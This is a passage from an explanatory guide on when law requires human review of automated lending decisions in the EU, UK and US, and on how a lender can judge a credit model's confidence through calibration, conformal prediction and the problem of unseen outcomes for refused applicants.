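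The settlement required Earnest to add the governance that the state considered missing: written policies for its use of algorithms, a team to oversee them, tests of its models for unlawful disparities, records of the models and tests, and compliance reports to the Attorney General. An oversight team is better than having no owner for the customer's outcome, but it can recreate the problem of many hands unless one member has to answer for its conclusions. A cheaper measure for the online lender is to list every policy rule alongside its models, with the name of the person who would have to defend the rule to a refused applicant.

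## When does the law require a person in the decision?

The online lender chose to let its head of customer outcomes reverse a refusal. In the EU and the UK, the law generally entitles refused applicants to have a person reconsider their case. US federal law entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal but not to a human reviewer.

Most of these laws treat a decision differently depending on when a person gets involved. If an underwriter properly considers an application before the lender decides, the decision usually falls outside the rules on automated decisions. If the software decides alone, those rules apply, and they often require the lender to offer a review afterwards. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 refusals in advance takes 250 hours, while offering reviews afterwards takes 12.5 hours if 5% of those applicants ask for one.

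One example can show how each law applies. An applicant for a personal loan has an estimated default probability of 12%. The lender's cut-off is 10%, so its website refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing her file.

### The EU's general rule: Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

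The law makes exceptions only if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

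The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but it may struggle to show that automation is *necessary*. It could argue that only automation can give 10,000 applicants a month an answer within seconds. A regulator could reply that lenders made loans for centuries without software, and that an answer the next day would be soon enough. The lender could instead rely on consent, but if applicants can get a loan only by accepting an automated decision, it is doubtful that they consent freely.

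The penalties can be very large. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (European Data Protection Board, October 2026) summarizes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts with persistently low ratings. The Dutch authority found that this violated Article 22 and that Uber had not told drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed. The fine was almost 2% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The case is relevant to banks that automatically freeze accounts when they suspect fraud, because losing access to an account can harm a customer as much as a suspension harms a driver.

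### When the credit bureau's score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The claimant, OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and the broad method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

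In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that two of Article 22's conditions were not in dispute, because SCHUFA produced its scores automatically and refusing credit is the type of decision the article covers. It was less clear whether a score is a "decision". The Court interpreted the word broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

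The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could ask the lender to explain the automated logic, but the lender did not know it, and SCHUFA, which did, would have no duty to tell her. Much the same division of knowledge left Equifax's consumers unable to trace the effects of their wrong scores.

The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". If the online lender's underwriters saw 1,000 applicants with poor bureau scores and refused 990, the score would look decisive. If they approved 350 after reading the files, the lender could argue that it had weighed the score against other evidence. The number of approvals is only indirect evidence, though, because careful underwriters might refuse 990 very poor applications for good reasons.

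The judgment also creates a difficulty for the bureau, which usually has neither a contract with the applicant nor her consent, and so has to rely on a national law that authorizes its scoring. The Court expressed serious doubts about whether the German provision on credit scoring was compatible with the GDPR, but left that question to the German court. The bureau therefore has a strong interest in how its customers use its scores, and could reasonably ask the online lender to show that it doesn't refuse people on the score alone.

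### What the applicant can ask the lender to explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know how the firm reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the customer must receive an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision.

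According to Data Protection Hub's summary of the ruling, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used. The company does not have to publish its algorithm, but a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Court suggested that it could help to explain how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

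The lender could tell the refused applicant that her two missed card payments in the past year raised her estimate from 8% to 12%, and that without them she would have been below the cut-off. If one of those payments was made on time, she can contest the decision with a bank statement. She could not do this if the lender said only that it "considers a range of factors relating to affordability".

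### Changes to EU law in 2026

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would have turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision, which would have settled the lender's strongest legal doubt in the lender's favour.

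Governments appear to have resisted the proposed changes to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to remove those changes. The Council has since agreed its negotiating position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. In the meantime, the original Article 22 applies.

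The new Consumer Credit Directive matters more immediately to a lender. National laws implementing it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so she can ask for a review even if an underwriter made the decision using a model's estimate.

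### The AI Act: oversight of the system

The EU's AI Act regulates the system that helps make decisions. It classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to assess people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance are also high-risk. Car insurance isn't included, so the system behind the insurer's instant quote in the earlier example would not be high-risk.

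Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

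Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. People working in AI often distinguish a *human-in-the-loop*, who reviews a decision before it takes effect, from a *human-on-the-loop*, who monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene. The lender could probably meet the AI Act's oversight duty with a human-on-the-loop. For example, the risk manager on duty could watch approval rates and stop the model if they fell from 60% to 20%. But this would not help an applicant who was among the 40% normally refused, so the lender would still need a reviewer under the other EU laws.

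These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the affected uses and warns firms not to treat the delay as a general pause.

Some systems may stay outside the duties for longer because the Act has a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarified its scope. In general, the duties reach a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. This gives a lender that launches in November 2027 an incentive to avoid changing its model, even though its applicants and the economy will keep changing. It may also be unclear whether retraining the same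 kind of model on newer data counts as a significant change in design.

The AI Act's exception for fraud detection removes fraud models from the Act's high-risk list but does not exempt them from the GDPR. For example, the GDPR still applied when Uber suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud.

### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the result in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a more permissive framework based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

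The largest change for lenders is that they can now rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against the applicant's. The online lender would no longer have to show that automation is necessary for the contract. Decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, are still subject to stricter conditions.

The lender must still tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations, and let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. The applicant with the 12% estimate can therefore get a human review in London as well as in Paris, but a lender in London can justify the automated refusal more easily.

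These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave its interpretation in draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person who is meaningfully involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
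- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person must review each decision before the firm applies it. If a lender's staff check 200 of 1,000 refusals, the other 800 are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. An underwriter who has three minutes for each case and sees only the score would probably fail this test, even if she has the authority to approve the loan, because she cannot take the relevant data into account.

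The ICO's draft takes a narrower view of what a system decides. A decision must involve some evaluation of personal information, beyond automatically applying a simple rule set by a person. Its example of such a rule is a business deciding in advance which payment cards to accept. A person also set the 10% cut-off, but it is applied to the model's evaluation of the applicant, so a refusal under it is clearly an automated decision.

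The lender's policy rules are more difficult. One of them, the address rule, turned away 400 applicants a month. On a literal reading of the draft, a person made those decisions when he wrote the rule, so none of the 400 has a right to a human review. This would be an odd result, because applicants turned away by the crudest part of the system would have fewer rights than those the model assessed individually. The lender could avoid the problem by offering reviews to both groups.

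The ICO's interpretation is not final. It closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases. In a draft impact assessment published with the guidance, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so they seem to need the help.

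British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU. A British applicant therefore cannot be sure that a credit bureau's score counts as a decision about her.

### US federal law: specific reasons, but no reviewer

Two federal laws cover the refusal in the United States, and neither requires a person to take part in the decision or to reconsider it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the credit bureau whose report it used and to tell her how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

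Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an applicant to identify what counted against her, such as missed payments. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Under the official commentary, if a lender combines a model with human judgment and the model's score caused the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the model scored. If she passed the model and an underwriter then refused her, the reasons must be the ones the underwriter considered. A lender that sends some cases to staff therefore has to record whether the model or an underwriter refused each application.

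The American rules on giving reasons also apply to refusals under policy rules. A lender that automatically refuses someone because of a single factor must disclose that factor. An American applicant refused under the address rule would therefore learn the real reason, while a British applicant might have no right to a review of the refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these duties to algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a creditor could not use a complex algorithm if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it added that picking the closest reason from a sample form was not enough if that reason did not reflect the actual cause. Circulars are guidance, which the CFPB can withdraw without changing the law, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. A lender should therefore base its notices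 on Regulation B, which makes no exception for models that are hard to explain, and check the current status of either circular before citing it.

### California and Colorado

California goes further than federal law, although mostly not for consumer loans. Its privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including lending, must comply from 1 January 2027.

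The rules contain one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no such person is involved, the business must tell consumers in advance, explain the decision on request, and let them opt out of the technology. The business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

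However, the privacy law behind these rules exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. It also exempts much of what the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. The information in a personal-loan application normally falls within these exemptions, so the applicant with the 12% estimate would probably have no right to an appeal in California. A sole trader who asks the same lender for a business loan might have that right, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects only people who get financial products for personal, family or household purposes.

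Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, SB 24-205, which would have let a refused borrower appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect, with SB 26-189, a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a person who receives an adverse decision can ask for human review to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. For example, a 15-minute review at $40 an hour would cost $10, so a lender might struggle to argue that it is unreasonable on a loan with an expected profit of $180.

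### One refusal under each law

The table applies these laws to the applicant with the 12% estimate, whom the lender refused without anyone seeing her file.

| Law | Must a person be involved? | What the person must be able to do | What the applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, on request | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision | An explanation, a human review and a chance to contest |
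| EU Consumer Credit Directive | On request | Review the assessment and the decision | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, to oversee the system | Understand, override and stop it | No individual review under the oversight duty |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | On request | Change the decision, with training and access to the relevant data | Information, a chance to respond and a human review |
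| US federal credit law | No | No requirement | Specific reasons, and a chance to dispute errors in her credit report |
| California, from January 2027 | Probably not, because of the financial exemptions | Interpret the output, analyze it with other information and change the decision | Probably nothing beyond federal law |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | On request, if commercially reasonable | Reconsider the decision | A human review, subject to the same limit |

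### No law sets a confidence level

None of these laws specifies how confident a model must be before a firm can act without a person. Their requirements depend on the effect of the decision, whether a person was genuinely involved, or how the firm used the system. A rejected applicant with an estimated default probability of 60% has the same right to a review in the EU or the UK as one with 10.5%, although the lender is far more likely to be right about the first.

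A vendor's claim that its model is "95% confident, so no review is required" therefore has no legal basis in any of these places. A lender also can't satisfy the law just by sending a chosen range of estimates to staff. Suppose an underwriter properly reviews every application with an estimate between 8% and 12%, and the software refuses everyone above 12%. The decisions within that range are not solely automated, but every refusal above it is, and those applicants most need a way to ask for a review.

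The ICO advises firms that make similar decisions at scale to apply the safeguards to every decision if they cannot confidently identify which people will be significantly affected. A bank that blocks card payments could have this problem. A blocked payment is a nuisance for most customers, but someone whose deposit on a flat is due that afternoon could lose the flat, and the bank's fraud model cannot distinguish these cases.

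A lender that operates in several of these places would probably find it simplest to offer a human review to everyone it refuses, including those refused by a policy rule. The reviewer needs the full file, enough time to read it and the power to approve the loan. The lender also needs to record the specific reasons for each refusal. The law largely takes for granted that such reviewers make better decisions than the model. It lets the lender choose which cases to review in advance, and the lender should be able to explain that choice to a regulator using its own data on errors and their costs.

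## What does a model's confidence score tell you?

A lender that wants to send its least certain cases to a person has to know what its model's "confidence" measures, and people use the word for at least three quantities. A vendor who calls a model 95% confident about an applicant may mean that she has a 95% probability of repaying, that her estimated probability is far from the cut-off, or that the estimate is reliable.

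Suppose the online lender's model gives two applicants an 8% probability of default. One has 15 years of loans and cards on her credit file, and the lender's analysts think her true probability is between 7% and 9%. The other has only a phone contract on her file, and her plausible range is 2% to 20%. Both predictions are two percentage points below the 10% cut-off, but the second is much less certain.

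If 8% is the right average for both applicants, the lender should expect the same profit from each, $120. Profit falls in a straight line as risk rises, so the chance that the thin-file applicant is safer than 8% offsets the chance that she is riskier. The ranges matter when the lender decides whether to find out more. The applicant with the long file would earn it between $60 and $180, so nothing it could plausibly learn would change its decision. The applicant with the thin file could earn it $480 or cost it $600, and a few months of bank statements might show which is more likely. A lender that chose cases for review only by their distance from the cut-off would treat these two applicants the same.

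### Why some estimates are less certain

Statisticians separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Even a lender that knew an applicant's probability of default was exactly 8% could not know whether she would lose her job next year. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), which is about medicine, divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds, and each has an equivalent in lending. Estimation uncertainty arises when the lender has few past borrowers like the applicant. Model uncertainty arises when two reasonable methods disagree, such as when gradient boosting puts the applicant's risk at 6% and a simpler regression puts it at 11%. Applicability uncertainty arises when a lender trains its model on salaried employees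 and then uses it for freelancers. A standard confidence interval covers only estimation uncertainty, so even a range of 2% to 20% may be too narrow.

The same paper argues that nobody has a truly individual risk. The 8% describes people who share the applicant's inputs, and a different choice of inputs would put her in a different group. *An Information-Geometric Framework for Bayesian Credit Risk Monitoring* (2026) similarly treats the probability of default as a summary of what the bank knows rather than a trait of the borrower. If the lender starts collecting rent records, the applicant's estimate could fall to 5% without any change in her finances.

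Thin files are a large source of uncertainty in American credit. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports on 50 million consumers to property and mortgage records. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. For minority or low-income mortgage applicants, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower than for others. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, while differences in the credit reports, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained roughly half of it. The online lender therefore probably needs more information about the thin-file applicant, rather than a more complex model, to narrow her range substantially.

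### How to check calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration applies to groups, because one borrower's repayment or default can't show that an 8% estimate of her default risk was wrong. For the same reason, nobody can generally check directly whether a range such as 2% to 20% contains a person's true risk (*Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, 2026).

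To test calibration, the lender can build a reliability table from loans old enough to show whether the borrower defaulted. The table sorts the loans into bands by their original estimates and shows the average estimate in each band beside the share of loans that defaulted. Suppose 5,000 loans give these results.

| Estimated probability | Loans | Average estimate | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap (points) |
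|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 2% | 1 |
| 2–4% | 1,500 | 3% | 90 | 6% | 3 |
| 4–6% | 1,200 | 5% | 96 | 8% | 3 |
| 6–8% | 800 | 7% | 72 | 9% | 2 |
| 8–10% | 500 | 9% | 55 | 11% | 2 |

Applicants to whom the model gave a 3% chance of default defaulted at a rate of 6%. The lender expected a profit of $420 on each of these loans but earned $240, a shortfall of $270,000 over the 1,500 loans. Because the loans still made money, the lender might not notice the error until it acted on the estimates. Suppose it cut its interest rate to attract more of these apparently safe customers, reducing its profit on a repaid loan from $600 to $300. It would expect to earn $129 a loan at a 3% default rate, but at the true rate of 6% it would lose $42 a loan.

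Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |d_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of loans in band b, N is the total number of loans, d_b is the observed default rate in the band and p_b is the average estimate. For this table, the ECE is (1,000 × 1 + 1,500 × 3 + 1,200 × 3 + 800 × 2 + 500 × 2) / 5,000, or 2.34 percentage points. Each point costs the lender $60 a loan, so the model overstated profit by about $140 a loan.

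This conversion to dollars works only because every gap is in the same direction. ECE ignores direction, so a model that was too optimistic about half the borrowers and too pessimistic about the rest could have the same ECE and still predict total profit almost perfectly. ECE also depends on the choice of bands. Liu uses the common choice of ten equal bands from 0% to 100%, which would put all the loans this lender approves in the lowest band.

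Chance also affects the result. The lender should have seen 45 defaults in each of the 2–4% and 8–10% bands. Bad luck could plausibly explain 55 defaults but not 90. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of ECE tends to overstate the true error. One reason is that ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. According to Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, no method can estimate ECE with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. They propose comparing cases that have neighbouring estimates instead of sorting cases into bands. A lender that reports a single ECE to its board should therefore include the table, which shows where the errors are and how many loans each figure is based on.

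### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The model in the table ranks borrowers well, since the observed default rate rises from each band to the next. AUC depends only on this order, so if the lender halved every estimate, the AUC would stay the same but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Conversely, if 7% of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone 7% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

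Developers often damage calibration while trying to improve ranking. Defaults and frauds are rare, so a developer may discard many of the ordinary cases until the two outcomes are equally common in the training data. The model is then trained on data in which defaults or frauds are much more common than in reality. Liu tested this technique, random undersampling, on five small public datasets. Average ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.186, while AUC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839, so a developer who checked only AUC might not have noticed the loss of calibration. On the one credit dataset, which has 1,000 records, ECE roughly doubled, from 0.093 to 0.181.

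Recalibration can repair much of this damage. The lender takes loans that it did not use for training, compares their scores with what happened, and fits a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. In the example, a raw score of 3% would become 6%. Neither method reverses the order of two applicants, but both can change who gets a loan. A raw score of 9% would become 11%, so the lender would refuse borrowers it used to approve.

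*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) gives a larger example, from the American online lender LendingClub. Tiwari trained a gradient-boosting model on loans from 2007 to 2016, used loans from 2017 for validation, and tested the model on 56,311 loans from 2018. The raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.286, probably because the training method gave extra weight to defaults. Recalibrating them with an S-shaped curve reduced the ECE to 0.059.

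The recalibrated model was still inaccurate. An error of 5.9 points would be worth about $350 a loan to the online lender, more than half its profit on a repaid loan. Part of the error may have come from a change in the default rate, which was 23% in the 2017 data and 16% in the 2018 data. Tiwari excluded loans that had neither been repaid nor defaulted on, so the 2018 figure may not represent all the loans made that year. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, where lower is better. The model scored 0.127, only about 4% better than the 0.133 it would have scored by giving every borrower the 2018 average.

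Recalibration also can't separate people who have the same score. Suppose 1,000 borrowers score 8% and 80 of them default, as expected. If 750 have long files and default at 6%, the other 250, who have thin files, must default at 14%, and the lender loses an average of $240 on each of them. The lender would see this only if it made a separate reliability table for thin files.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

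Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a model that a firm already has. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out a common version, which the lender could apply as follows:

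1. Train the model on some past loans and keep 999 others as a calibration set.
2. Score how badly each calibration loan fits the model's estimate. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A borrower with an 8% estimate scores 0.08 if she repaid and 0.92 if she defaulted.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 loans this is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.09.
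4. For a new applicant, calculate the score for each possible outcome and keep the outcomes that score 0.09 or less. An applicant with an 8% estimate scores 0.08 for "repay" and 0.92 for "default", so her set contains only "repay".

Conformal prediction can guarantee that at least 90% of its prediction sets will contain the true outcome. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will need larger sets. The main condition is that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*).

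However, the 90% is an average over all applicants, so a method can achieve it while failing completely on the cases that matter most. Suppose 70 of the 999 borrowers defaulted. The lender approves nobody with an estimate above 10%, so every default scores at least 0.90. The 900 loans within the threshold were therefore all repaid. The method achieves its 90% without including the true outcome for any borrower who defaulted.

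A firm can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each outcome. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) compared the two approaches on 15 datasets in which one outcome was rare. With a single threshold, coverage of the rare outcome got worse as that outcome became rarer. Separate thresholds raised it to an average of 92.2%, against a target of 90%. For the online lender, though, the set for almost any applicant near 8% would contain both "repay" and "default", which is accurate but adds little information beyond the 8%.

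Conformal sets also don't distinguish the two applicants at 8%, because with this simple score, people with the same estimate get the same set, whatever is in their files. A related method, Venn-Abers prediction, gives a range for the probability itself, and *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the width of that range to measure uncertainty in medical decisions. But Venn-Abers prediction normally works from the model's score alone, so the lender would have to apply it separately to thin files to get a wider range for them.

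The guarantee can disappear when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but none covered more than 25% on a different group of patients. A recession or a new advertising campaign could also change a lender's applicants, though perhaps less drastically.

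The online lender has a more basic problem because its calibration set contains only people it approved, but it needs reliable estimates for everyone who applies.

### The outcomes a lender never sees

If the lender refuses an applicant because the model gives her a 40% probability of default, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The lender can use its data to check whether estimates below 10% are accurate, but not estimates above 10%. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), which used loan applications to CommBank, an Australian bank, formalizes this distinction: a model trained on funded loans estimates the probability of default *given that the bank funded the loan*.

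Data on micro-loans in Spain shows how large the difference can be. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the lender Monedo's records of 39,579 applicants it had accepted, 18,047 it had rejected and 1,967 it had approved at random. Among the accepted applicants, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

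Collecting more data on people whose outcomes a firm sees does not tell it about the people whose outcomes it doesn't see. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which a firm sees outcomes for only 25% of a population. The other 75% could all have defaulted or all have repaid, and the firm's records would look the same. Mansouri suggests making an explicit assumption about how far the odds of default can differ between otherwise similar people in the two groups. Suppose approved applicants of a certain type default 10% of the time. If the odds for refused applicants of that type could be between half and twice as high, their default rate could be anywhere from 5.3% to 18.2%. If the lender approved them, it might earn an average of $284 on each at the lowest rate or lose $491 at the highest.

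The calculation needs some approved applicants of every type. A strict cut-off leaves none above 10%. Underwriters approve a few by overriding the cut-off, but those applicants may not be typical. If an underwriter approves an applicant at 15% because of a letter confirming a new job, that applicant is probably safer than others at 15%. A lender that recalibrated its model on such loans would underestimate the risk of other applicants at that score.

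When a bank uses a fraud model to block payments, it may never find out whether a blocked payment was honest unless the customer calls, and a fraud it lets through may go unnoticed. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats confirmed frauds as reliable and all other cases as unknown. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and the bank fails to confirm a fifth of them, the fraud rate in its records will be 0.8%, and a model that matches those records perfectly will underestimate fraud.

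### Reject inference

The cheapest remedy is *reject inference*, in which the lender estimates how the people it refused would have behaved, for example by assuming that they resemble approved applicants with similar files. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested this type of assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten ways of training a model, using Monedo's random group as the test. Ignoring rejected applicants gave an AUC of 0.798. Assuming all of them would have defaulted reduced it to 0.668. The researchers' own method gave the best result, 0.817. It discards the rejected applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones, labels only the remaining cases with the clearest scores, and retrains the model until its estimated performance stops improving. Across four measures, only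 four of the nine alternatives ranked better on average than ignoring rejected applicants.

The researchers had more success using rejected applicants to evaluate a model than to train one. They filled in the missing outcomes at random, based on each person's earlier score, and averaged the results over many repetitions. With accepted applicants alone, estimates of the model's AUC were typically off by 0.123. With the filled-in outcomes, the error was 0.011. They calculated that better evaluation could add about $29 of profit per $375 loan, compared with $3 for better training. These figures come from a simulation based on one lender, so they may not apply elsewhere, and several of the researchers worked for that lender at the time. Still, it seems plausible that better evaluation would add more profit than better training, because a lender that knows its model is too optimistic can at least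 lend more cautiously.

### Approving a random sample

Reject inference relies on assumptions about how rejected applicants would have repaid, while approving a random sample of applicants provides real outcomes. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a lending platform that went further than Monedo and approved every application for three weeks. The platform normally approved about 37% of first applications.

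The online lender could run a smaller test. Suppose it would normally refuse 4,000 applicants a month but approves 40 of them at random. If a quarter of these borrowers default, it loses an average of $900 per loan, or $432,000 over a year. The year's 480 outcomes are enough to estimate the default rate among applicants it would normally refuse to within about four percentage points.

The test would be worth its cost if it uncovered a mistake as large as the earlier one, in which refusing 1,000 applicants with a true default probability of 5% cost the lender $300,000 a month. If those 1,000 were among the 4,000, they would receive about 120 of the test loans, and only about six of those would default. The lender would still have to work out what those 120 applicants had in common.

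The lender could reduce the cost of test loans by choosing the sample more carefully. A test loan to someone with a true default probability of 12% costs the lender $120 on average, while one to someone at 40% costs $1,800. Mansouri's rule for choosing which missing outcomes to collect ranks them by how much uncertainty each removes per dollar. He tested it by hiding known repayment results and then revealing about 16% of them. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when he used the rule, compared with 16% when he chose at random. Those outcomes already existed, whereas a lender has to make a loan to create one. If the lender samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to record each applicant's chance of selection and correct for it in the results.

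Borrowers can be harmed too. In the example, the lender expected many of the 480 borrowers not to repay. About 120 would default, which could damage their credit records. Some countries also restrict lending to people who are unlikely to repay. A bank testing its fraud model faces fewer of these problems, because it can limit the test to small payments and refund any customer who loses money. If it let through 1,000 suspect payments averaging $80 and 30% were fraudulent, the test would cost about $24,000.

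### Using loans from other lenders

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repay. Blattner and Nelson used such records to see whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. To check this measure, they looked at approved applicants and found that defaults on other loans were highly correlated with mortgage defaults.

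For the online lender, this is cheaper than making test loans and puts nobody into new debt. But it doesn't cover applicants whom every lender refused, who may well be riskier than those who found a loan. The loans also differ, so someone who keeps up a $150 monthly car payment because she needs the car to get to work might not repay a $10,000 personal loan.

The lender should also ask for actual repayment records rather than new credit scores. When Kozodoi and colleagues used bureau scores to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, their model did slightly worse than one that ignored those applicants. A bureau score is also an estimate, and it may have the same gaps as the lender's own. Either way, the lender has to keep data on people it refused and obtain more later, so it needs a lawful basis and a date for deleting the data.

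## At what confidence level should a person review the case?

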